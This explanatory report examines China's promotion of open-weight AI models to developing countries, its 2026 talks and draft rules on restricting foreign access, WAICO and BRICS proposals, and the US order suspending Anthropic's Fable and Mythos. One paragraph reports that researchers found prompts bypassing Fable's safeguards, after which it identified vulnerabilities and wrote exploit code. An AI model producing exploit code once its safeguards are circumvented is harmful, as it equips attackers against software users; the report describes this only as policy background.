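# China's offer of open AI models to developing countries and its proposed export restrictions

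## Open models, foreign access and the talks reported in July 2026

China's government recommends the country's freely downloadable AI models to developing countries (here, those the World Bank classifies as low- and middle-income) as a development tool that is cheaper and less restricted than American models. In the summer of 2026, Chinese ministries were discussing with some of the country's largest AI companies whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, and in October two ministries proposed export controls. Can a state offer its AI to poorer countries as a shared resource while restricting foreign access to its best models?

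A health ministry in Jakarta or a start-up in Nairobi can gain access to a Chinese model in several ways, and a rule that blocks one of them may not affect the others.

### Three ways to use a model from abroad

A language model consists of a program and a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer's computers adjust these numbers during training until the model predicts text well. Running the model requires the file and enough specialised chips, so anyone who lacks either has to use it through a provider that has both. Providers measure and price that use in tokens, which are units of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word, so a 1,500-word report is roughly 2,000 tokens.

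With API (application programming interface) access, the customer's software sends text over the internet to the provider's server, which returns an answer. The provider usually bills by the token. An app or chat website works in much the same way, except that a person types the text and the developer supplies the whole product. With local deployment, the user downloads the model's weights and installs them on servers the user controls. The model can then run without an internet connection.

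| Way of using the model | Who can cut the user off | Who sees the data | Who pays for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | The provider, or a government with power over it | The provider | The provider buys or rents the chips; the customer pays per token |
| App or website | The developer, an app store, or a government at either end | The developer | The developer, which may or may not earn it back from subscriptions |
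| Local deployment | Nobody, for a copy already on the user's own machines | The user | The user, who also needs engineers |

In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable and Mythos models for all users because a US order had barred foreign nationals from using them and the company could not verify nationality in real time, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). A developer cannot disable a local copy of a model this way. It can take the file off the download site or stop publishing new versions, but copies already downloaded will keep running.

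That independence requires suitable hardware. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters fills 500 gigabytes of memory, about thirty times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes has. Small models run on a single graphics card or a phone, but they are less capable.

Downloadable weights also allow a cloud company in Singapore or São Paulo to run a Chinese model and sell API access to it. Customers then depend on that cloud company and send it their data, and the Chinese developer has no part in the transaction. Users who can't afford the servers for a large model can still benefit from its public weights, because several hosts can compete to run it for them. A limit on downloads would affect these users too if it kept hosts from getting the weights.

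The controls China proposed in October would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

### "Open source" and "open weight"

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through services that its developer controls or authorises. Companies often make both kinds. The Straits Times notes that Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai all do.

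"Open source" is an older software term for programs whose human-readable code anyone may study, change and pass on. Applied strictly to AI, it requires the code and the training data as well as the weights. With the weights alone, a university in Dakar can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on its own examples, perhaps in Wolof, and can keep the result for as long as it likes. But it cannot find out which texts the model originally learned from, rebuild the model from the start, or produce its successor by the same method. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, probably the best-known Chinese model families, have been released with weights and technical reports but without the full training data, so in the strict sense they are open-weight models.

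Chinese officials call them open-source all the same. The foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did so by name on 9 July 2026, in a reply recorded in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on July 9, 2026* (2026). Later that month an industry ministry official, Wang Weiming, announced that global downloads of China's "open-source AI models" had passed 10 billion, as Global Times (2026) reported. (That figure counts downloads, so it gives little idea of how many people use the models.)

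Much of this is habit. Journalists and developers outside China also blur the two terms, and the news outlet Semafor wrote of "open-source models" when it covered the July talks. But the broader term also suits Beijing's argument. In the same reply, Mao called open-source AI "humanity's common asset". That description fits a project that outsiders could continue without its founders. It fits an open-weight model less well, because outsiders have only what the company has already published. They will get the next version only if the company chooses to publish it and its government allows it. A policy that affected only future models could therefore change the value of China's offer, even if every existing download remained available.

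### What Reuters reported

Citing three people familiar with the discussions, Reuters reported on 7 July 2026 that Chinese authorities had met top technology companies over the previous month to discuss possible restrictions on overseas access to China's most advanced AI models, including some not yet released. The Ministry of Commerce, which oversees export regulations, led the meetings, and officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, attended. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were among the companies present. Z.ai is by far the smallest of the three, but its GLM-5.2 model had just attracted attention in Silicon Valley for nearly matching the leading American models at a fraction of their cost.

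The more specific claims have fewer sources. All three of Reuters' sources described the talks. Two said that participants had discussed limits on both closed models and "more open versions". Two said that the scope was still under discussion and that the limits might apply only to future models. Only one said that officials had discussed making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law, and that they had raised possible new restrictions on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups. None of the three was authorised to speak to the press, and Reuters did not name them. As far as Reuters could establish, officials had not decided anything. It could not learn how the restrictions would work, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect.

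Two of the sources also said the talks were motivated by Chinese authorities' deep worry that Mythos, which Anthropic designed for cybersecurity professionals, could exploit software vulnerabilities and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. The consultancy Trivium China, in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026), interpreted the talks as an attempt to gain a power Beijing lacked. The US government was working with its leading AI companies to control who got dangerous tools, while Chinese regulators had no standard way to block a model before release or decide who could have it.

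Such a power would be hard to apply to open-weight models. A company can block foreigners from its API reasonably well, but once it publishes a model's weights, one person inside China can download them and post them elsewhere. In practice, keeping an open-weight model from foreigners means not publishing its weights or giving them only to approved recipients. Reuters reported that a May roundtable of Chinese legal experts, summarised in a journal of the Supreme People's Court, had suggested something close to this approach. Participants proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced technologies. For the most sensitive frontier models (the most capable ones of their time), they suggested a ban on public release or a restriction to domestic use. This was advice from lawyers, and Reuters did not link it to what the ministries discussed.

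On 22 July TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) relayed a more definite account from the Financial Times, which reported that the commerce ministry was consulting major AI and semiconductor companies, again including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (under its other name, Zhipu). Officials were considering limits on sending training data abroad and on foreign downloads of the weights behind the most advanced models. Overseas customers would keep online access. Both reports name these three companies, which makes it more likely that the talks took place much as Reuters described them, though the two newsrooms may have spoken to the same few people. A limit on downloads would worsen the problem for poorer countries by removing the only form of access that nobody can later withdraw.

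The two government bodies and the three companies did not respond to Reuters. The foreign ministry's published transcripts for 8 July and 10 July do not mention the report. The closest the ministry came to commenting was on 9 July, when a reporter from the Brazilian outlet UOL asked whether cooperation with developing countries on open-source AI would deepen. Mao answered that Chinese models had made AI more accessible and affordable, "especially" for developing countries, but did not mention the reported talks. On 27 July China's Ministry of Commerce, which had led the meetings, sided with companies that wanted to use "Chinese open-source AI models" and told Washington to stop threatening Chinese firms with sanctions. The two governments were then arguing over Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's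 Question* records that American critics accused Moonshot of distilling US models, or training its own model on their output, and that the commerce ministry rejected the charge.

All of this is consistent with the Reuters report, because a ministry can defend foreigners' use of the models already in circulation while it considers holding back later ones. Trivium China (2026) wrote on 25 July that Xi Jinping had both promoted open source and emphasised risk in a speech in Shanghai. It said the emphasis on risk suggested that stronger controls on new open releases and on the distribution of weights might follow.

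### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model whose low cost and strong performance bring Chinese AI to worldwide attention.
- April 2026: China's state planner orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up.
- June 2026: The US order on Fable and Mythos takes effect; Chinese ministries and AI companies are meeting by about this time.
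- 7 July 2026: Reuters reports the meetings.
- 16 July 2026: Representatives of 29 countries sign the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a China-led body, in Shanghai; Moonshot releases Kimi K3 the same day.
- 17 July 2026: Xi promises developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, according to the foreign ministry's transcript for that day.
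- 22 July 2026: TechRepublic relays the Financial Times report on limiting downloads of weights.
- 16 October 2026: Two ministries publish draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, and exporters must register certain transfers from that day.
- 22 October 2026: DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).
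- 15 November 2026: Public consultation on the draft closes, with registration to continue until final rules replace it.

Observers have drawn three conflicting conclusions from these events. Semafor concluded that curbs on open models could undermine Beijing's pitch to lower-income countries. Chinese analysts cited in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) see no conflict, because companies that comply with the rules can still export restricted technologies. The Economist doubted the offer itself. At the foreign ministry's press conference on 16 July, a Chinese state broadcaster asked about the magazine's view that China's open-source AI is a trap and a risk for the countries that embrace it.

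## Beijing's case for open models as a development tool

Chinese officials argue that AI will drive economic growth, but that poorer countries can't train leading models or count on renting American ones. They say downloadable models solve both problems, because these countries can adapt them to their own languages and keep their data at home. They conclude that China is the better partner because it publishes good models of this kind at little or no charge.

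### The argument step by step

In the speech that opened Shanghai's World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi called AI "a new engine of world economic growth" and compared it with steam power, electricity and the internet (Xi, 2026, *Full text*, official English version). He also warned of a "new historical injustice" if the gap between countries persists. The comparison implies that access to AI affects which countries industrialise and which fall behind.

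The examples come from state media. *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (羊川历, 2026), a Xinhua article, reports that feeding drones and water sensors introduced under a Chinese-Southeast Asian pilot programme have helped Cambodian shrimp farmers more than triple their annual income per hectare. It also describes a power-grid model that China's State Grid uses at its Brazilian subsidiary and a Huawei system that monitors South African railways. These may all be useful, but they are finished, Chinese-designed systems, and the article does not link any of them to a model that others can download. They are better evidence that AI can help poorer economies than that open weights do.

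The shortage of computing power is easier to document. Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to an African Data Centres Association survey that 羊川历 cites. No government can train a frontier model without a large number of chips in one place. A government that rents does not need its own chips, but it needs the permission of the provider and the provider's government. The US order of June 2026, over which developing countries had no control, gave Beijing its best evidence of this. Semafor reported that the sudden loss of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos caused "massive disruptions" for companies and governments outside the United States.

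But the same shortage limits what open weights can do. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, Associated Press, 2026). Even heavily compressed, it would fill about 1,400 gigabytes of memory. A country with hardly any data centres cannot run many copies. The argument is therefore strongest for small models, or for large ones that a regional cloud company runs for many customers.

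The case for open models is strongest when it rests on what users can do with the weights, because that argument would hold even if Beijing's motives were entirely selfish. Luigi Gambardella, president of the business association ChinaEU, told Xinhua that open-weight models let universities, companies and developers build local applications. Semafor relays an argument from Noema Magazine that Western models also carry built-in behaviours, and that open weights at least let someone change them. The China analyst Samm Sacks makes a similar point about Chinese censorship, saying that "users can change content restrictions".

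The benefits of open models don't by themselves make China the better partner. An American or French company that released equally good weights would serve Zambia equally well. The case for China also requires that Chinese companies keep publishing models near the frontier and that their rivals don't. Chinese state media have concentrated on the rivals, describing American technology controls as an attempt to build an "AI Iron Curtain", according to *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026). In a commentary on 16 July, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, promised "another order" built on an open-source ecosystem. Officials have offered much less assurance that Chinese companies will keep publishing their models, which was the subject of the July talks.

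### How the offer took shape, 2023 to 2025

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and China resubmitted its text to a UN commission two years later, as UNCTAD's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025) records. Lim and Wen summarise the initiative as a call for every country to have equal rights to develop and use AI. The Chinese text also asks governments to give equal weight to development and security, so Beijing's offer included a security clause from the start, three years before the first reports that it might withhold models.

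In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus, without a vote, a resolution initiated by China on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. Capacity-building means training people and helping countries acquire the equipment and institutions to use a technology. Such resolutions recommend action but do not oblige anyone to fund it. In September 2024 China followed with an AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which covers infrastructure, industry, training, data management and security, according to Global Times (2025). China has since held several workshops on AI development, governance and application, according to China Daily (2026).

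China's foreign ministry published a fuller programme, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, in July 2025. The plan calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity", a phrase Chinese officials have repeated since. In the newsletter Sinocism's translation, it proposes "cross-border open-source communities" and the open sharing of basic resources. It also promises to help countries, "especially in the Global South", develop AI suited to their own conditions.

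In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Published weights come close to meeting this definition, because copying them costs almost nothing and the developer cannot recall the copies. API access does not meet it, because every answer uses computing time and the provider can close an account. A model becomes a public good only when its developer publishes the weights, and under current practice a company in Beijing or Hangzhou makes that decision.

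The state has built its diplomacy around open models that companies were producing for their own reasons. Lim and Wen note that the openness of leading Chinese models suits Xi's message, though "not necessarily by geopolitical design". The State Council later stressed the value of a flourishing open-source ecosystem in its *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, the 2025 policy for spreading AI through the Chinese economy under the name "AI+". That September, China proposed an AI+ International Cooperation Initiative at UN headquarters in New York, according to Liu (2026) in the People's Daily article *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth*.

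### Geneva and "token diplomacy"

In July 2026 a large delegation of Chinese officials and executives went to Geneva for AI for Good, a summit run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The heads of the leading American AI companies stayed away. During the summit, China convened the Group of Friends of Global Governance, a group of governments it had formed the year before to counter American and European influence. According to Semafor, dozens of Chinese speakers explained to ministers from countries including Pakistan, Russia and Zambia how open-source AI could help their economies. The summit took place about a week before Xi's Shanghai speech and within days of the first report that Beijing might restrict its best models.

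One of the speakers was Wang Jian, who designed Alibaba's cloud business and now runs a government-backed AI research institute. Wang told Semafor on the sidelines that China's AI could be a "resource" for other countries, much as energy is. "Having a choice for the rest of the world is very important," Wang added.

Wang's comparison is a good one, though it also shows a limit of open models that Wang perhaps did not intend. API access is like gas imported through a pipeline, which the seller can shut off. A downloaded model is more like an imported solar panel, which keeps producing electricity after relations with the seller have broken down. But panels age, and a country that wants better ones must go back to the manufacturer, as it would for a better model.

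Under the Belt and Road Initiative, China spent more than a decade building ports, railways and telecom networks in developing countries. Semafor argues that it now puts its effort into supplying AI tokens, a strategy the outlet calls "token diplomacy". The label fits only customers of a Chinese API or cloud, who import their tokens from China. A hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers produces its own tokens, and China supplies it with nothing after the download.

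### What Xi promised in Shanghai

Xi's appearance at the World AI Conference in 2026 was his first since the event began in 2018, and a sign of how much weight Beijing now gives to AI diplomacy. In his speech he urged countries to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". He used the words "open source" only there, and gave much more room to security, asking governments to build laws, monitoring and emergency systems that keep AI "always under human control". In the same passage he objected to "overstretching the national security concept" and to placing one country's security above that of others, clearly referring to the United States without naming it.

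He then announced three things China would do over the next five years. It would offer developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars. It would set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. And it would enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI-based weather-warning system.

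Five thousand places over five years is a thousand a year, or seven or eight annually for each of the world's roughly 130 low- and middle-income countries. That could matter in a small state where a handful of engineers run the government's computer systems, but it is modest by China's own standards. Two months later Xi told another summit that China had trained more than 200,000 professionals in the five years since it launched its Global Development Initiative, which is forty times as many.

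On the day of the speech, the state planning agency and other departments released an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan. Its eight initiatives include wider access to computing power, jointly trained specialists and "open-source ecosystem sharing", according to Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026). China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that the planners encourage countries to build international open-source communities together and want the ecosystem to be "open, inclusive, secure, and well-governed". Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) adds that China will set up platforms for industrial cooperation and promote AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user.

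Reuters reported that the planning agency was also one of the two government bodies in the meetings on restricting foreign access. Its officials were apparently working on wider sharing and on possible limits in the same few weeks. They may not have seen a contradiction, since the phrase "secure, and well-governed" leaves room for withholding a model the government considers dangerous.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

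Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, and Xi repeated the proposal on 1 November 2025 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea. Xi hoped it would provide "public goods on AI" through cooperation on development strategies, rules and technical standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Less than a year after Li's proposal, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

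The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the first signatories included ten African and twelve Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela. No member of the European Union signed. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His attendance and remarks were a diplomatic success for Beijing, although WAICO is independent of the UN.

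The powers of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are less clear. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation in Shanghai that will promote cooperation and governance and guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", but it includes no budget, voting rules or power to bind members. A year earlier, the Chinese diplomat Ma Zhaoxu had said that WAICO would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026) calls the July action plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list", though the plan never mentions WAICO. If so, a Chinese government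 agency wrote WAICO's first work programme before its members had ratified the agreement.

China was the first country to ratify the agreement creating the organisation, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November. By then the organisation had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), but it was still preparing to become fully operational.

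George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the Associated Press that WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group that cooperates on AI supply chains. Pax Silica's members include Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel, the Philippines and India. Pax Silica focuses on who makes chips and supplies minerals, while WAICO's stated focus is standards, rules and training. WAICO therefore has more obvious things to offer a poor country that makes no chips.

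### The BRICS proposal

Xi made his most direct proposal on open models in New Delhi on 13 September 2026, at the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. He promised that China would be "a pioneer in establishing a BRICS AI open source community" (Xi, 2026, *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II*). He said China would also support cooperation on developing and applying large language models, and hold seminars and training courses. He gave no dates or funding amounts.

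Where the English text says "community", the Chinese text in Xi (2026), *习近平在金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤第二阶段会议的讲话（全文）*, uses *zhuanqu*, a dedicated zone or section. Chinese websites often use the word for a special area of a larger site, so it could mean a page for BRICS users on a platform that a Chinese organisation runs, whereas "community" suggests members who contribute and decide together. Outsiders can't tell which it will be until China builds it.

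The joint declaration by Xi's fellow members asked for cooperation on access to AI resources but did not mention his proposal. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, concluded that the pitch "did not carry the room". That is somewhat harsh, because the leaders issued the declaration on Saturday and Xi gave this speech on Sunday. Still, governments usually settle such proposals before a summit, and India, the host, belongs to Pax Silica. China will have an easier time in 2027, when it hosts the summit. Official Chinese commentary around the New Delhi meeting indicated that the country should restrict access to the most powerful features of AI models, according to BISEP's *Xi pitches AI vision at BRICS summit as China competes with U.S*, a summary of a Japan Times report.

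### Promises, money and results

| What China has offered | Money announced | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 training places by 2031 | No sum in Xi's speech | China Daily reports AI workshops held before the pledge |
| AI centres with six regional groupings | No sum in Xi's speech | Announced in July 2026 |
| MAZU weather warnings for 30 countries | No sum in Xi's speech | In use in Pakistan, Ethiopia, Mongolia and Djibouti by July 2026, according to 羊川历 |
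| WAICO | No budget in the foreign ministry's announcement | Agreement signed; China has ratified it; not fully operational in November 2026 |
| July 2026 action plan | No sum in the summaries by Xinhua and Lexis China | Published with 10 case studies of Chinese AI cooperation |
| BRICS open-source community | No sum in Xi's speech | Proposed in September 2026 |
| Downloadable models | Developers bear the cost of training | Available now |

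Several of these promises were less than five months old in early December 2026, so the small number of results in the table proves little. Downloadable models, in the last row, are the most valuable part of the offer and the only part that anyone in a developing country can use today without waiting for an official programme. Yet neither of Xi's speeches committed China to publishing another one. The government has promised courses, centres and forums, while the models have come from companies, which have not promised to keep releasing them.

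### What Chinese companies stand to gain

Companies that give away an expensive product usually hope to sell something else. A ministry that downloads a free model still needs servers, which it can buy from Huawei or rent from Alibaba, and engineers to install the model and connect it to the ministry's records. Engineers trained by Chinese instructors on Chinese software will probably find it easiest to order more of it. This commercial interest is relevant to Wang Jian's comparison with energy, because he built the Alibaba cloud business that would sell the computing power. Semafor notes that this business is now growing faster than Amazon's, though from a smaller base.

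Beijing makes the connection openly. Xi spoke in Shanghai of "openness and win-win", and in New Delhi he followed the open-source proposal with plans for a BRICS cloud platform and help in building smart factories. Huawei used the Shanghai conference to show the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a large AI computing system. Visitors, including 177 major procurement delegations, announced intended purchases worth 20.36 billion yuan ($3 billion), a quarter more than the year before, according to China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). These are not contracts, and some of the buyers are from China. The total also covers everything at the fair, including humanoid robots and robotic hands.

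Influence over standards may be worth more to China in the long run. Semafor compares the situation to solar panels and electric cars, where cheap Chinese exports set the pattern others followed and helped Chinese firms dominate the market. It adds that Chinese companies helped write UN standards for facial recognition, which many developing countries then adopted. A US State Department spokesperson told Semafor that such partnerships lead to "dependency on Chinese infrastructure" and poor technical standards.

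For developing countries, the commercial motive is partly reassuring, because a company that earns money from follow-on sales has a more dependable reason than generosity to keep releasing models. That reason is stronger for some companies than for others. Alibaba can profit when a customer runs a free Qwen model on its cloud. A start-up such as Moonshot has no comparable cloud business and depends more on selling access to its own models, so it may lose a sale when a customer downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere.

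Giving away a model also secures later sales less reliably than building a railway secures orders for spare parts, because open weights run on American chips and in American clouds too. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the country's ICT Commission, told Semafor that the national AI project he is developing will let start-ups build on either Chinese or American models. Cameroon is testing a small model for its civil servants that was trained on government data and runs on an IBM mainframe.

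## The argument that restrictions would undercut the offer

Semafor made this argument on 9 July 2026, in one sentence of a short item about the Reuters report. It wrote that curbs on Chinese open models could raise costs for many American businesses and "could also undermine Beijing's pitch" that these models, unlike the more restrictive and expensive American ones, can be a development tool for lower-income countries. The item did not explain the claim and credited earlier Semafor reporting.

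Semafor sent its earlier report, *China pitches the world on open-source AI* (2026), from Geneva the day before. It describes the pitch but does not mention curbs on foreign access. It also calls the pitch "implicit", so the wording is the reporter's summary of several speeches, not a promise by any official. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a Chinese government think tank, came closest to stating it, telling a panel that open source is "good for all countries and all groups and all people". The idea that curbs would hurt the pitch is thus Semafor's own inference, hedged with "could". Neither report quotes a government that has had second thoughts about the offer.

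The inference is still reasonable, because restrictions could make China look more like the United States, make it a riskier supplier, or weaken its claim that open models are an "international public good".

### The contrast with American restrictions

Much of the offer's appeal comes from US restrictions on access to American models. On 17 June, five days after the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's best models, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited all countries to join a new AI cooperation organisation. The leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had just been discussing whether to reserve American models for "trusted partners", according to TNW's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026). If Beijing now keeps its own best models at home, governments in developing countries could fairly ask how China differs from the United States. Tan's *China wants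 the world to use its AI* (2026) describes Beijing's competing objectives of controlling its most valuable technologies and making Chinese technology indispensable to everyone else.

The contrast rests on claims about price and access, and limits would affect the two differently. In June DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million tokens of output and Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50, according to Gordon's *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026). A limit on downloads would not change DeepSeek's own prices, but it would weaken the competition between companies that host models, which keeps prices down. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) counts 131 companies, up from 78 a year earlier, serving models through OpenRouter, an American marketplace offering hundreds of models. Even then, Chinese models would probably still cost far less than Fable.

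The claim about access is easier to challenge. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that by September Anthropic had made Fable 5.1 generally available and restricted only Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity. If Beijing withheld one or two dangerous models and let foreigners buy access to the rest, China and the United States would have much the same policy. China would still differ by offering downloadable models just below the frontier.

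Chinese laboratories have released the biggest and strongest open model in nearly every month of 2026, according to figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face cited in Nolan's *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). American companies could narrow the gap. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) notes that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for lower US barriers to open-source AI. By late August, however, recent American releases had generally not matched Kimi K3's scale. For now, a narrow restriction would therefore still leave a considerable difference between the Chinese and American offers, but a broad one would remove it.

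People have made the same argument against Washington. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, relayed a warning that the June order "may undercut the very pitch" of a programme that apparently promotes American AI abroad. Unlike China's proposed restrictions, the American one took effect, so its consequences offer a test of the argument.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had released the two models three days earlier. They share one underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners.

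The government's letter did not detail its security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that bypassed Fable's safeguards. Fable then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

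The order took effect immediately. Since Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, it switched both models off for everyone and left its others on. Few companies can have built much on a model that had been on sale for three days, though Semafor wrote of "massive disruptions" abroad. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post on the episode, the research firm Forrester said that companies hadn't integrated Fable deeply, so Anthropic's direct losses were limited.

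Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of American organisations, in a letter that did not mention any change to the restrictions on Fable. On 30 June the government lifted all the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the models or share them with foreigners inside the country, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. His wording shows that the June order was a licence requirement. Such a requirement can thus work as a ban from the evening it arrives if nobody holds a licence yet.

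Fable also came back with a stricter filter, which Anthropic had added to satisfy the government. Anthropic admitted that the filter would block harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. API customers have to accept such changes, unlike users who run downloaded weights.

Paul Triolo of the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to explore alternatives, including "capable Chinese open-source models", until Washington explained its criteria.

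### Z.ai's opportunity

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 within days of the American order. The company wrote on social media that "frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people" and that it should not be possible to withdraw it at any moment under a handful of rules. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30 percent in a day. The model has an MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and Tom's Hardware also compared that licence with the order.

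TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reported that Z.ai also took part in the talks on limiting foreign access, which ran over the month before 7 July. Z.ai may therefore have been publicly denouncing withdrawal while its government was privately discussing it. Even if Z.ai promised never to withdraw a model, it could not guarantee that Beijing would let it publish the next one.

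### Did the order drive users to Chinese models?

Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last week of June, more than double the figure at the end of May and 78 percent more than American models, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, a republished Nikkei Asia article. The article says that the risk of sudden suspensions led more companies to adopt Chinese models, but it does not test this. Its headline attributes the increase to US firms, but the token counts appear to cover all of OpenRouter's more than 8 million users.

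*Quantitative Analysis* breaks June down by week and shows where Z.ai's growth came from, though it gets a few dates wrong and counts only prompt tokens (the text users send to a model).

| Share of OpenRouter's prompt tokens | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
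| Google and OpenAI | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

The blog's own numbers suggest that most of Z.ai's gain probably came from other Chinese companies, although the blog concludes that it came from Anthropic. The five Chinese developers in the table together had 67.6 percent in the week of the order and 65.8 percent two weeks later. Developers missing from the table gained almost five points, but even if all of them were Chinese, the total Chinese share would have risen by only about three points. The blog's daily counts for Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, also imply that Z.ai started with a share of between 1 and 2 percent.

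Anthropic's fall also looks smaller when measured from the week before the launch of Fable, which came in the week of 9 June. From that earlier week, Anthropic lost 1.5 points of market share, but the market was growing and its traffic rose from about 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 5.6 trillion.

Chinese models had also been gaining ground. Their share of tokens among open models on OpenRouter rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026), published in April. In March they led American models of every kind for a third straight week, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*. A later run in first place reached its thirtieth week on 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*, so it began around the start of May, about six weeks before the order.

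Price explains much of this shift. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved much of its work to GLM and Kimi in response to rising fees, and its chief executive said this and other steps had cut its AI bill nearly in half. Spending records from Ramp, whose customers are American businesses, also make it hard to attribute much of the shift to the order. Nolan reports that Fable made up only 6 percent of the tokens these businesses bought from Anthropic. The share of AI-buying businesses that paid for platforms serving open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent in July. But Anthropic made the largest gain of any company in July, right after the suspension, and 43.5 percent of the businesses were then paying for its models.

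The order may still have helped GLM-5.2, which came out when the best American coding model was unavailable and developers were angry and looking for alternatives. Because the two events were only days apart, nobody can separate the effect of the order from that of a good, cheap new model. A fair reading is that the order helped one Chinese company win attention but did little to change a trend that was already steep.

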